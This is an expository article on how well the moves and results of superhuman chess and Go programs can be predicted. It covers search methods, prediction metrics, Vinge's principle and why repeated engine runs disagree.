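# Predicting the Play of Superhuman Game-Playing Programs

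## The programs, and what there is to predict about them

Computer programs now play chess, Go, shogi (Japanese chess) and the main forms of poker better than any person. The turning point in chess came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, and in Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Several of the strongest programs are free to download, so anyone can run one, collect millions of its moves and check predictions against what it plays. The target program is the one whose play someone tries to predict, and the predictor is whatever makes the prediction, whether a person, another program or a trained network.

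### A position as a tree

Suppose a chess game is down to three pieces: a white king on e6, a white pawn on e5 and a black king on e8. (Letters name the columns, numbers name the rows, and White's pawns move toward higher numbers.) It is White's turn. The pawn cannot move because White's own king stands in front of it, and the rules forbid the king to step next to Black's. White therefore has four legal moves, which take the king to d6, f6, d5 or f5. Each leads to a new position with its own legal moves. Black has three after the king moves to d6, for example, and five after it moves to d5. These positions and the ones that follow form a game tree, with the present position at the root and a branch for every legal move. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 30 to 40 legal moves for a typical chess position, so the root alone has that many branches, and nobody can draw the whole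 tree.

The value of a position is the result to expect from it, say +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After the step to d6 or f6, White wins by force, because the king escorts the pawn to the last row, where it becomes a queen. After the step to d5, Black draws by moving the king to d7 or e7. Black's other three replies lose, but Black chooses the reply, so the step to d5 is worth 0. In general, a position takes the highest value among its continuations if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. This rule is called minimax.

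Counting pieces would not find the right move here, because White is a pawn ahead after all four. Distinguishing the two wins from the two draws requires search, which means looking ahead through the continuations. A policy is a rule or network that gives each legal move a probability without searching. A good one might give d6 and f6 0.48 each and the other two moves 0.02 each.

A perfect player in this position will move to d6 or f6, but we can't predict which just from knowing that it plays perfectly.

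### Alpha-beta search with a fast evaluation

Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers develop, uses the older of the two main designs. It looks ahead to some depth, scores the positions it reaches in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and uses minimax to carry those scores back to the current position. The result is the principal variation, the line of best moves for both sides, and the program plays the first move of that line. In the basic scheme Regan describes, when moves tie for best, the program chooses the one it examined first.

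Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as a full search with less work. Suppose White's first move turns out to be worth 3, and the program then finds that one of Black's replies to the second move holds it to 2. The program can stop examining the second move, because Black's remaining replies could only lower its value and White already has a move worth 3. The search also uses an upper limit. In Regan's worked example, it enters a position with a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 6, and some move there scores 7. If the 6 came from an alternative that the opponent had earlier in the tree, the opponent will never allow this position, so the program drops it.

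The savings depend on trying good moves first, so programs search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and use the results of each round to order the moves for the next. Regan estimates that when the cutoffs work well, they reduce the 30 to 40 legal moves in a position to about 6 effective branches. Riskier shortcuts, such as searching low-ranked moves less deeply, reduce that number to under 2. But these shortcuts can cause a program to miss a good move for several rounds, so the move it plays depends on its shortcuts and when it stops searching, as well as on the position.

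People used to write the evaluation by hand. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a small, very fast neural network, and its alpha-beta search uses the network's output as the value of a position. Version 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation altogether. For version 19, released in September 2026, Stockfish's developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a strong network from its rival, Leela Chess Zero. The two programs' evaluations therefore now partly share an origin, although they search in very different ways.

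### Tree search with a self-taught network

The other design comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero, which replaced the handwritten knowledge with one neural network (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The network takes in a position and outputs a policy **p** (a probability for each move) and a value *v* (the expected result).

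A Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then runs many simulations from the current position. Each one walks down the tree, choosing at every step a move with a high average value so far, a high policy probability and few visits. At the edge of the explored tree the network evaluates the new position, and that value enters the averages of all the moves on the path. A common form of the selection rule picks the move *a* with the largest

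Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the move's average value, P(a) its policy probability, n(a) its visits, N the visits to all moves in the position and c a constant. Say c is 1 and N is 100. A move with average value 0.6, probability 0.4 and 30 visits scores about 0.73. A move with average value 0.5, probability 0.1 and only 2 visits scores about 0.83, so the next simulation tries the second move although it looks worse. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, or draws one at random in proportion to the visits.

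The network starts out random and learns from self-play, that is, from games the program plays against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, **π** is the share of visits that the search gave each move, and the last term, which has its own constant c, keeps the network's parameters θ small. The middle term shrinks as the policy gets closer to **π**. So every program of this design contains a fast network trained to predict the move distribution that its own slow search will produce.

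AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, while the 2017 version of Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won their 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. DeepMind never released AlphaZero. The program's public successors are Leela Chess Zero and KataGo. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela Chess Zero as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, and KataGo applies much the same design to Go.

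### How strong they are

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The expected score between two players depends only on the difference in their ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score a little under 76% of the available points, whether the two are rated 1400 and 1200 or 3400 and 3200. Among humans, the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500. Magnus Carlsen led the world in December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were both 12 points behind him, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026).

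Programs have much higher Elo ratings than people, but the difference can't be found by simple subtraction because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), posted for a group of volunteer testers, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting pieces, and 3829 in another shuffled variant, a difference of 264 points for the same program. Regan also points out that games between computers do not connect to the human ratings. The Swedish testing association SSDF tied its scale to games against people in 2000, and on that scale Leela became the first program to pass 3600, with 3610 points in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). That suggests a gap of roughly 800 points to the best human, though the tie to human games is a quarter of a century old and the figure is loose.

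The strongest programs are close in strength. On Banks's Fischer random list, a newcomer called Reckless leads Stockfish 18 by 8 points, which is within the margin of error, and the commercial program Torch and Leela are within 13 points of Stockfish. Long matches separate them better. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* records that Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship between January and April 2026, winning its twelfth season title in a row. Leela had been the runner-up in each of the six previous seasons, and Monroe and colleagues list a cup and two shorter tournaments that it won ahead of Stockfish. These scores need some care because the organisers start the games from openings that favour one side, and the programs take turns with the better side. The African Chess Confederation explained in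 its report on an earlier final that the match would not separate the programs otherwise.

In Go, the handicap a human needs for an even game measures the program's advantage. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played an official match against KataGo in 2026 with two extra stones on the board and more time on the clock. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes these terms as meant to make the chances about equal. Shin won 2–1, according to Live in the Future.

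### What one may try to predict

The plainest target is the next move. The predictor names one move, the program plays, and the two agree or they do not.

A predictor can instead give a probability for each legal move, which also shows how uncertain the prediction is. This suits programs that do not always play the same move in the same position, and games such as poker, where good play is random.

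A whole line is much harder to predict than a single move. If a predictor gets each move right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets five moves in a row right about 8% of the time. In practice errors cluster, because some positions leave much less choice than others.

A plan, such as "White will trade queens and then advance on the left", leaves the exact moves open, so it may come true even when every prediction of a single move fails. Predictions of plans are hard to score because neither design needs to write down a plan; the search trees hold positions, visit counts and other numbers. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what would count as the plan coming true.

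Finally, a predictor can forecast the result of the game without predicting any moves. The value output of AlphaZero's network is such a forecast. Ordinary evaluations also work as forecasts. Regan plotted Stockfish 7's evaluations of human games against the points the players went on to score, and found that a smooth S-shaped curve fit the data almost perfectly. The curve was steeper for players rated in the 2600s than for players in the 1600s, who more often lost an advantage.

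### How to score a prediction

The match rate is the share of positions in which the predictor's first choice is the move the target program plays. Researchers who model human players call this move-matching accuracy. Random guessing among 35 legal moves scores about 3%. A score of 100% may be impossible for any predictor. Monroe and colleagues note that the maximum for Leela's self-play moves is well under that, because the process involves chance and some positions have several best moves.

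The top-three rate is more forgiving and counts a success whenever the program's move is among the predictor's first three choices.

Log-loss scores a predictor's probabilities by averaging, over all positions, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the move the program played. For a single position, the loss is 0 if the predictor was certain of the right move and 3.56 if it spread its probability evenly over 35 moves. Near-certainty in a wrong move gives a higher loss, which grows without limit as the probability given to the played move approaches 0.

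Rank correlation compares the predictor's ranking of all the legal moves, from best to worst, with the ranking given by the program's own evaluations. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed). In Spearman's version, swapping the top two of four moves lowers it from 1 to 0.8. The same swap turns a match into a miss, so a predictor can understand most of a position without improving its match rate.

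Value lost is the value of the program's move minus the value of the predicted move, both as estimated by a strong search. It measures how much someone loses by acting on a wrong prediction. The usual unit is the centipawn, although a pawn matters far more in a level position than in one that is already won.

Suppose two predictors are tested on the same ten chess positions, and each correctly predicts the program's move in six. Predictor A always gives its first choice a probability of 0.6. In its four misses, it ranked the program's move second, at 0.3, and its first choice was 5 centipawns worse than the program's move. Predictor B always gives its first choice a probability of 0.97. In its four misses, it gave the program's move 0.001, behind at least three others, and its first choice was 100 centipawns worse.

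| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 60% | 60% |
| Top-three rate | 100% | 60% |
| Log-loss | 0.79 | 2.78 |
| Average value lost (centipawns) | 2 | 40 |

The log-loss is (6 × 0.51 + 4 × 1.20) / 10 ≈ 0.79 for A and (6 × 0.03 + 4 × 6.91) / 10 ≈ 2.78 for B. Nearly all of B's loss comes from its four misses. Someone who copied A's choices would play almost as well as the program, while someone who copied B's would give away a pawn in four positions out of ten.

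A prediction can also score badly on log-loss and well on value lost. Suppose that in the earlier pawn ending a predictor puts 0.97 on the step to f6 and 0.01 on each of the other three moves, and the program steps to d6. The prediction is a miss with a log-loss of 4.61, worse than the 1.39 from spreading the probability evenly over all four moves. The value lost is zero, because f6 and d6 both win.

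## Why exact prediction seems to require equal skill

Anyone who can predict a player's moves can also play them, so it seems to follow that nobody can exactly predict a player stronger than themselves. This idea is called Vinge's principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Similarly, an author can't give a character cleverer plans than the author can think of. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reference site Arbital, quotes Vinge's account of once trying to write about a character smarter than himself. His editor, John Campbell, rejected the story on the grounds that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

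### The argument

The usual example is Deep Blue, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the core of the argument. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. Suppose someone can name, without a machine's help, every move that Deep Blue is about to play.
2. That person can play the same moves in a game of their own.
3. How well someone plays depends only on the moves.
4. So that person plays as well as Deep Blue.
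5. No unaided person plays that well, so nobody can do what the first step supposes.

The last step of the argument is much better supported for today's programs than it was for Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by only 3.5 points to 2.5.

Strictly, the argument shows only that the predictor could play as well as Deep Blue, not that they would choose to. A reader's comment under *more on predicting agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two people who each foresee the other's strategy but think their own is better, so at least one of them sticks with a worse strategy. In chess this distinction hardly matters, because a player who kept losing to moves they had foreseen would soon start copying them.

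The argument also covers programs that choose their moves at random. Someone who knew the exact probability of each move could pick moves at random with the same probabilities, and would play as well as the program on average.

Arbital restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play, since a program can't be superhuman where people already know the best moves. A glossary entry, *rich domain*, places tic-tac-toe at the bottom of a scale that rises through chess and Go to the real world. But chess also contains many simple positions. A person who has studied the pawn ending with the kings on e6 and e8 plays it perfectly, so no program can play it better. The principle therefore applies to whole games but doesn't settle whether the same is true of single positions.

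People judge some chess positions better than Stockfish does. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A person can see that the game will be a draw. Stockfish gives White a winning score until its search gets deep enough to reach the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

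Equal skill isn't enough for exact prediction. In the pawn ending, more than one move was consistent with perfect play, and two programs with the same rating can play different moves in many positions. If someone became as strong as Stockfish, Vinge's principle would no longer rule out predicting its moves, but they would still have to work out which of several good moves it would play.

### What a machine changes

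The words "without machine aid" are important in Arbital's version. A reader there objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but the Stockfish that played AlphaZero examined 70 million positions a second. A person who checked one position a second without sleeping would need more than two years to reproduce one second of its search.

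So the principle limits what an unaided person can do in the time available. Someone with a laptop and a copy of the program can predict its moves exactly without learning any chess. This is consistent with the principle, because the person and the laptop together play as well as the program.

### Getting most of the moves right

The argument rules out naming every move, but a predictor who can't do that can still know a lot. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can infer about an AI system's decisions in a new environment. It defines weak predictability as the ability to rule out at least one decision, and strong predictability as the ability to rule out all but one. In chess, even a beginner can nearly rule out many moves, such as those that give away the queen for nothing. Suppose a beginner correctly rejects 25 of 35 legal moves and spreads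 probability evenly over the other 10. The expected match rate is only 10%, but the log-loss falls from 3.56 to 2.30.

If the program makes 40 moves in a game and the predictor's errors are independent, a predictor with a 70% match rate gets all 40 right about 6 times in 10 million (0.7⁴⁰). With a 95% match rate, it succeeds about 13% of the time. To predict every move in half of all games, it needs a match rate of 98.3%.

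These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the predictor's errors are independent. Suppose instead that it predicts every move correctly in half of the games and gets each move right 90% of the time in the other half. Its match rate is still 95%, but it now reproduces about 51% of the games.

### Why a few misses can be so costly

A predictor that is right 95% of the time misses two moves in a 40-move game, on average. Someone who copies its choices might still play far worse than the program, because good moves do not make up for bad ones. Under minimax, the best move preserves a position's value and no move raises it, so 38 perfect moves can't restore what two bad ones lost unless the opponent also makes a mistake. If the two misses lose 300 centipawns each, roughly the value of a knight, the average loss is only 15 centipawns a move, but a strong opponent will still almost certainly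 win.

A weaker predictor's misses also tend to come in the positions where the program gains its advantage over weaker players. Nearly everyone predicts that a program will recapture after losing a piece, and weak players would make that move too. The predictor is more likely to go wrong when the program has found something that the predictor can't see.

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured how much a few strong moves improve a player's results. The study was about cheating, in which a player secretly uses a program for a few moves and plays the rest alone. Both players were copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500, roughly that of a person past beginner level. A third copy, at the maximum setting of 3190, could replace a small number of White's moves. Keren averaged each result over a million games, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

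| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.51 |
| 1 move, at a random time | 0.512 |
| 5 moves, at random times | 0.585 |
| 1 move, when it gains enough | 0.656 |
| 1 move, best timing rule | 0.705 |
| 2 moves, best timing rule | 0.822 |
| 4 moves, when they gain enough | 0.907 |

"When it gains enough" means the helper steps in once its move would raise White's expected score by more than a fixed threshold, about 0.2 for a single move. The best timing rule compares the gain from helping now with the expected gain from waiting. One well-timed move is worth more than five made at random times, because in most positions White's own move is nearly as good, or White soon wastes the improvement.

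People would gain less, because they are worse at turning an advantage into a win. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the 1500-rated programs scored 0.81, while human players with similar ratings on the site Lichess scored 0.64. Keren subtracts 0.08 to allow for this difference, which puts a person with one well-timed move at about 0.63.

The experiment shows how much can depend on one or two positions. A predictor that matched the program everywhere except in those positions could have an excellent match rate and still be a much weaker player. The experiment doesn't measure this directly, because it adds strong moves to weak play.

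### Predicting the result

A stronger program's moves are harder to predict, but its victory is easier to predict, a combination Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only choose the best move they can find, so believing that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change their guesses. It does make them more confident that he will win. Yudkowsky compares this to riding to the airport with a local driver, when the passenger can predict the destination but not the turns.

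One commenter there found this unremarkable, since a thermostat set to 20°C also makes the temperature predictable, even though nobody knows when the heating will switch on. That seems right, and it helps explain the chess case. The result is predictable because the program chooses its moves to produce that result and can adjust to whatever the opponent does.

Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show that predicting moves is different from predicting results. On each turn, a spectator assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's legal moves, such as 5% to each of 20 moves. RandomBlue chooses its moves by drawing from those probabilities. The spectator's prediction for the next move is then the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue plays a move that looked bad to the spectator, the move is probably better than it looked,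 but if RandomBlue plays it, it is probably bad.

This is true even though the moves determine the result, because the spectator's probabilities leave out the belief that whatever Deep Blue plays will probably be good. Someone who could calculate every consequence of the rules would know which moves were good. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about Stockfish 17: a surprising move from a stronger player is evidence about consequences of the rules that the observer had not worked out.

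The Elo system puts numbers on such forecasts. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, at a gap of 400 points, and 1/1.01, or about 0.99, at 800 points. Leela is rated roughly 800 points above the best human, so the human should score about one point in a hundred games, for example from two draws. Real results are a little less one-sided than the formula predicts. Regan notes that players rated 200 points higher score under 75% in practice, because the ratings are uncertain.

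The formula can also convert scores into rating differences. In Keren's experiment, White's score of 0.705 with one well-timed move corresponds to playing about 150 points above the opponent's level, and its score of 0.907 with four moves to about 395 points above. The helper was 1690 points stronger than White, so even four well-timed moves closed less than a quarter of the gap, and the rest of the helper's strength is spread over the other moves of the game.

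*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends forecasting outcomes for AI systems in general. It argues that predicting success and safety is often more useful than predicting a system's full behaviour. One of its examples is forecasting a video game's score from the teams' line-ups.

### Why the best programs draw so often

Between programs of equal strength the formula gives 0.5, which could mean that each wins half the games or that every game is a draw. In chess it mostly means draws. AlphaZero outscored Stockfish by enough to suggest a gap of about 100 Elo points, but 72 of their 100 games were draws, so someone who forecast a draw every time would have been right in most of them.

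The likely reason is that chess is a draw with best play. Regan describes this as a near-universal belief about the starting position, though nobody has proved it. If it is true, a player can lose only by making a large enough mistake or enough small ones, which the best programs seldom do from a balanced start.

Draws also limit how high a chess rating can go. Regan sets out an argument that today's strong programs could perhaps draw some fixed share of games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If a program drew 20% of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, it would average 0.1 points per game, and the perfect player's rating would be only about 380 points higher. Regan adds that the program might have to choose slightly inferior moves at random, because otherwise an opponent who could foresee its fixed weaknesses might beat it every time.

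Unbalanced openings solve the organisers' problem by starting the game near the border between a draw and a win, where a small mistake is more likely to change the result. If one program wins with the better side and draws with the worse, it wins the pair 1.5 to 0.5. Games from these openings separate the programs better and are harder to forecast.

Ties are usually impossible in Go because komi, the compensation White receives for moving second, usually includes a half point. A single point on the board can therefore decide the game, so an even match between equal Go programs is close to a coin toss.

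### Chess and Go on boards of any size

Vinge's principle assumes that a game is too complicated for perfect play, and results from computational complexity bear on this assumption. Theorists generalise the game to an n × n board and ask how the work of finding the winner grows with n. Demaine and Hearn survey the results in *Playing Games with Algorithms*. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, which means that some algorithm can solve it in exponential time and that every algorithm needs exponential time on the hardest positions. In their version, each side has one king, and the numbers of the other pieces grow with the board, except for knights, which the proof doesn't need.

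Such proofs encode computations as chess positions. As Regan explains, for any computer program that runs within a given amount of memory, one can construct a position, on a large enough board, that is a win exactly when the program stops with the desired answer. A fast way to judge every chess position would therefore be a fast way to answer all those other questions. If the fifty-move rule is also extended to larger boards, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete instead. Solving it then takes only a moderate amount of memory, but most theorists still expect it to take more than a moderate amount of time.

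J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. Demaine and Hearn report only looser bounds for other rules, including those that forbid players from repeating any earlier board position.

These theorems don't settle how hard chess is on the ordinary board. Chess on 64 squares has a finite number of positions, so in theory a gigantic table could list the best move for each one, and looking up a move would take constant time. The theorems also concern the hardest possible positions, which may look nothing like those in real games.

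They are even less informative about how hard it is to predict a particular program. Stockfish searches only for a limited time, so a second copy with the same settings needs no more work to predict a move than the first needs to choose it, however hard perfect chess may be.

The theorems suggest that there may be no shortcut to perfect play, and experience with small boards fits this. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes a program that proves the value of 5×5 Go in 16 minutes with six parallel threads, where the previous best took 5.25 hours with six processes. The largest boards it solves have 30 points, while the standard Go board has 361. Even on boards this small, the result can depend on the rules. On a 4×7 board, Black wins all 28 points under one rule about repeated positions and only 12 under another.

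### The claim that any smarter agent is unpredictable

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) extends the argument from board games to everything a smarter-than-human system does. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

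Yampolskiy himself limits the claim, accepting that statistical predictions can do better than chance and that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps. He cites Deep Blue and AlphaZero as evidence, since their developers knew the programs would try to win but not which moves they would play.

Like Vinge's principle when it is stated without the words about machine aid, the proof overlooks that a person can predict a program by running a second copy of it, without being as smart as the program. Deep Blue's developers didn't know its moves in advance, but they could have run the program first. Yampolskiy also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that some complex programs can't be predicted without running them, but this doesn't rule out predicting them by running them.

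His appeal to Rice's theorem has a different problem. The theorem states that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers a related argument by pointing out that this limit doesn't make every particular program unpredictable. Its example is a program that prints one sentence and stops. A chess program is far more complicated, but it also stops when its time runs out, so an observer can find out what it plays by running it.

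Being smarter overall also doesn't mean making a better decision every time. Anyone who knows the pawn ending can predict that a superintelligence playing White would move its king to d6 or f6 if it wanted to win. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues more generally that people can at least exclude some possibilities, for instance by using the laws of physics. In chess the rules alone exclude all but a few dozen moves.

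How often a player surprises someone is a poor measure of its strength. Yampolskiy also suggests estimating how surprising an agent will be from the difference in intelligence between it and the predictor, but a player that chooses its moves by rolling dice is very hard to predict and very bad at chess. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a system less competent than people could still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to consider.

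It is much easier to see the point of a move after a program has played it than to pick that move beforehand from several reasonable ones. The chess evidence that some people cite against the idea that superhuman play is alien therefore doesn't show that people can predict such play. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AlphaZero taught itself openings that people had played for centuries, and that experts can explain why most of its moves are reasonable candidates. Commenters replied that Go looks different and that richer domains may differ more.

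## Predicting a program by running it again

The most direct way to predict a program's move is to give a second copy the same position and see what it plays. Whether the two agree depends on their settings. In *arm 1 cpu 1 thread and stockfish nondeterministic*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, a user reports playing the same seven opening moves against Stockfish many times on an old phone. With one processor thread (a single stream of calculation), Stockfish gave the same replies and evaluations every time. With two threads, the evaluations and sometimes the moves varied.

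### What has to be the same

A copy is certain to match the original only if both use the same program version, network weights and settings, search the same number of positions, have the same contents in their memory tables, and run on the same number of threads (in practice, one).

An old version of a program can be a poor predictor of the current one. A test on the chess-programming site rebel13.nl measured how often pairs of programs choose the same move in 8,238 positions. Stockfish versions one year of development apart agreed in 74% of positions, versions five years apart in 50%, and versions nine years apart in 39%. Unrelated programs agree in about 35–40%, so by this measure a nine-year-old Stockfish predicts the new one no better than an unrelated program does. The programs searched only one ply (one move by one side) ahead, so the test mostly compares their evaluations.

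New weights also change the moves, even when the rest of the program stays the same. In 2019 the forum member Kai Laskos tested Leela Chess Zero with networks from three separate training runs, allowing a tenth of a second per position. Any two networks led to the same move in 71–75% of positions.

Some settings that look harmless affect which move the program chooses. A player on the site Lichess reports in *why does stockfish say 1g3 is the best opening for white* that Stockfish recommended one first move when set to display three candidate lines and a different one when set to display four or five. The developers warn in Stockfish's FAQ that displaying extra lines lowers the quality of the best move it finds, because the program spends part of its effort on the other lines.

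The memory table, usually called the hash table, stores results for positions the program has already searched and keeps them from turn to turn for reuse. A copy that receives only the current position starts with an empty table and may search differently. To match the target program exactly, the copy has to follow the whole game and search the same amount at every turn. If the target program searches its guess at the opponent's reply while the opponent is thinking, the table's contents also depend on how long the opponent took.

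### How the clock breaks the match

In a normal game the program stops when its time for the move runs out, and two computers rarely search exactly the same number of positions in that time. This usually makes no difference, but finishing one more round of Stockfish's search can change the move. In a test position that jomega examined in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, Stockfish 14 chose a queen move at depth 15, had dropped it by depth 22 and was back to it at depth 24. A copy on a slightly slower machine could easily stop before such a change and play a different move.

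The same problem affects research. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), used Stockfish to label millions of chess positions, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per evaluation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that other researchers can't reproduce this labelling engine because its quality at that limit depends heavily on the chip. Limiting the number of positions searched instead of the time avoids the problem.

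### How parallel search breaks it

Threads in a parallel search usually share one memory table. Suppose two threads are about to search the same position. In one run, the first thread finishes before the second arrives, so the second uses the result in the table. In another run, the second arrives a few microseconds sooner, finds no result, and searches the position itself, perhaps to a different depth. The scores can then differ slightly between the two runs, which leads them to cut off different branches and search increasingly different positions. The exact timing depends on what else the computer is doing.

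In *Parallel search*, a programmer named Cardoso asked whether such variation meant his program had a bug. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, answered that it was normal. The number of positions searched varies, the score can change, and less often the best move changes too. In *stockfish different evaluation values*, a user reported that Stockfish 9, running on two threads, recommended a queen move with a score of −52 centipawns. After a restart, it recommended a bishop move in the same position, with a score of −50.

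Fixing the search depth doesn't guarantee that a multithreaded program will search the same way when run again. A reply to Richardson in *Parallel Search to Fixed Depth* explains that when one thread finds a good enough move, the program stops the others, which may have searched a little more or less than in the previous run.

Programmers could force the threads to work in a fixed order, but the threads would then spend much of their time waiting for one another. In *Crafty 25.6 search stability*, a user got repeatable results from Crafty with one thread but not with four, and called this "broken by design". Hyatt replied that synchronised threads would perform terribly, and that results vary in every parallel chess program that gains speed from its threads. Stockfish's developers recommend using nearly all of a computer's threads, a setting that gives the strongest play but is also one of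 the hardest to repeat.

### Deliberate randomness

Stockfish does not choose moves at random when it plays at full strength. In *Stockfish randomicity*, amchess had noticed it playing different moves from the same position, went through the search code for the cause, and found a random term only in the part that weakens the program for human opponents. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) describes how, in that part, Stockfish evaluates several candidate moves at a shallow depth and adds a random bias, which can rank a weaker move first. The effect is large enough that when Keren, who used weakened copies for the cheating experiment, recorded positions and short sequences of moves from 100,000 games, almost all of them were different.

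AlphaZero-type programs can choose a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited it, and many programs choose their first moves from a book of known openings. A start-up log that Richardson posted in *Crafty To 27+ Ply* shows Crafty set to pick book moves at random, with some weighted more heavily than others. A second copy can reproduce such random choices only if it also has the same sequence of random numbers.

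### How often programs agree with themselves

Don Dailey, who co-wrote the chess program Komodo, wrote the tool used for the 8,238-position test. In *Similarity Detector Available*, he and other forum members compared programs with themselves at about a tenth of a second per move.

| Program | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|
| Komodo 1.2 | 71.0% |
| RobboLito 0.09, one core | 73.9% |
| Houdini 1.5, two cores | 67.8% |
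| Spark | 99.3% |

The RobboLito and Houdini figures compare nearly identical releases. Dailey thought that about 70% was right for most programs and that Spark's figure had to be an error. Allard Siemelink, who had run Spark, was more worried about Komodo, because a program running on one core should repeat its moves except for differences caused by small variations in timing.

Siemelink was right that something was wrong with the data. Spark and Komodo agreed in under 4% of positions, far below the usual level for unrelated programs. He suspected that one missing move near the start of Spark's list had shifted all the later ones. But if both Spark lists had the same shift, they could still be compared with each other, and their 99% agreement could be real. Komodo got only about three-quarters of the processor's time during its run, which may have made its stopping points unusually erratic.

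The test positions also make agreement difficult. Ferdy (2019), in *Why all Lc0 runs result in such similarity of quiet moves selection?*, had Stockfish score the best two moves in each one. The two scores were less than 25 centipawns apart in about 60% of the positions, so a small disturbance could reverse their order. The 70% figures come from old programs choosing moves very quickly in positions of this kind. A program that searches a fixed number of positions on one thread should come much closer to 100%.

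### The accuracy ceiling

When a program varies its moves, a predictor's best choice in each position is the move the program plays most often there. The accuracy ceiling is the average probability of that move over all N test positions:

ceiling = (1/N) · Σ max p(a | s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the program plays move *a* in position *s*, the maximum is over the legal moves, and the sum is over the positions.

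Suppose a program always plays the same move in half the positions, and in the other half plays one move 60% of the time and another 40%. The ceiling on prediction accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%.

A single run of a second copy scores less than this. In the split positions, the two copies agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the overall match rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 76%. Running the copy many times and predicting its most common move gives 80%.

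A self-agreement rate therefore gives a range for the ceiling. In any position, the chance that two independent runs agree is at most the probability *m* of the most likely move, and at least *m*². If a program agrees with itself at an average rate *r*, its ceiling lies between *r* and √*r*. Komodo agreed with itself 71% of the time, so its ceiling would be between 71% and 84% under those test conditions.

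Measuring the ceiling directly takes many runs per position. With only a few, chance tends to make the most common move look more common than it is. If a program chooses each of two moves half the time, the more common one will make up about 62% of ten runs on average. One remedy is to find the most common move in one set of runs and count how often it appears in another.

The ceiling on prediction accuracy depends on the program and its settings rather than on the game. Laskos imagined two perfect players in positions of which 60% have a single best move and 40% have two equally good ones. If both choose at random between equal moves, they agree 60 + 40/2 = 80% of the time. Another forum member, Uri Blass, objected that many positions have more than two equally good moves, which would make the figure much lower. But a deterministic program always breaks a tie the same way, so its ceiling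 is 100% however many equally good moves there are.

### Predicting a long search with a short one

An exact copy is no help if the target program runs on a large machine and the predictor has only a laptop. The predictor then has to stop the search early and hope that the rest of it would not change the move.

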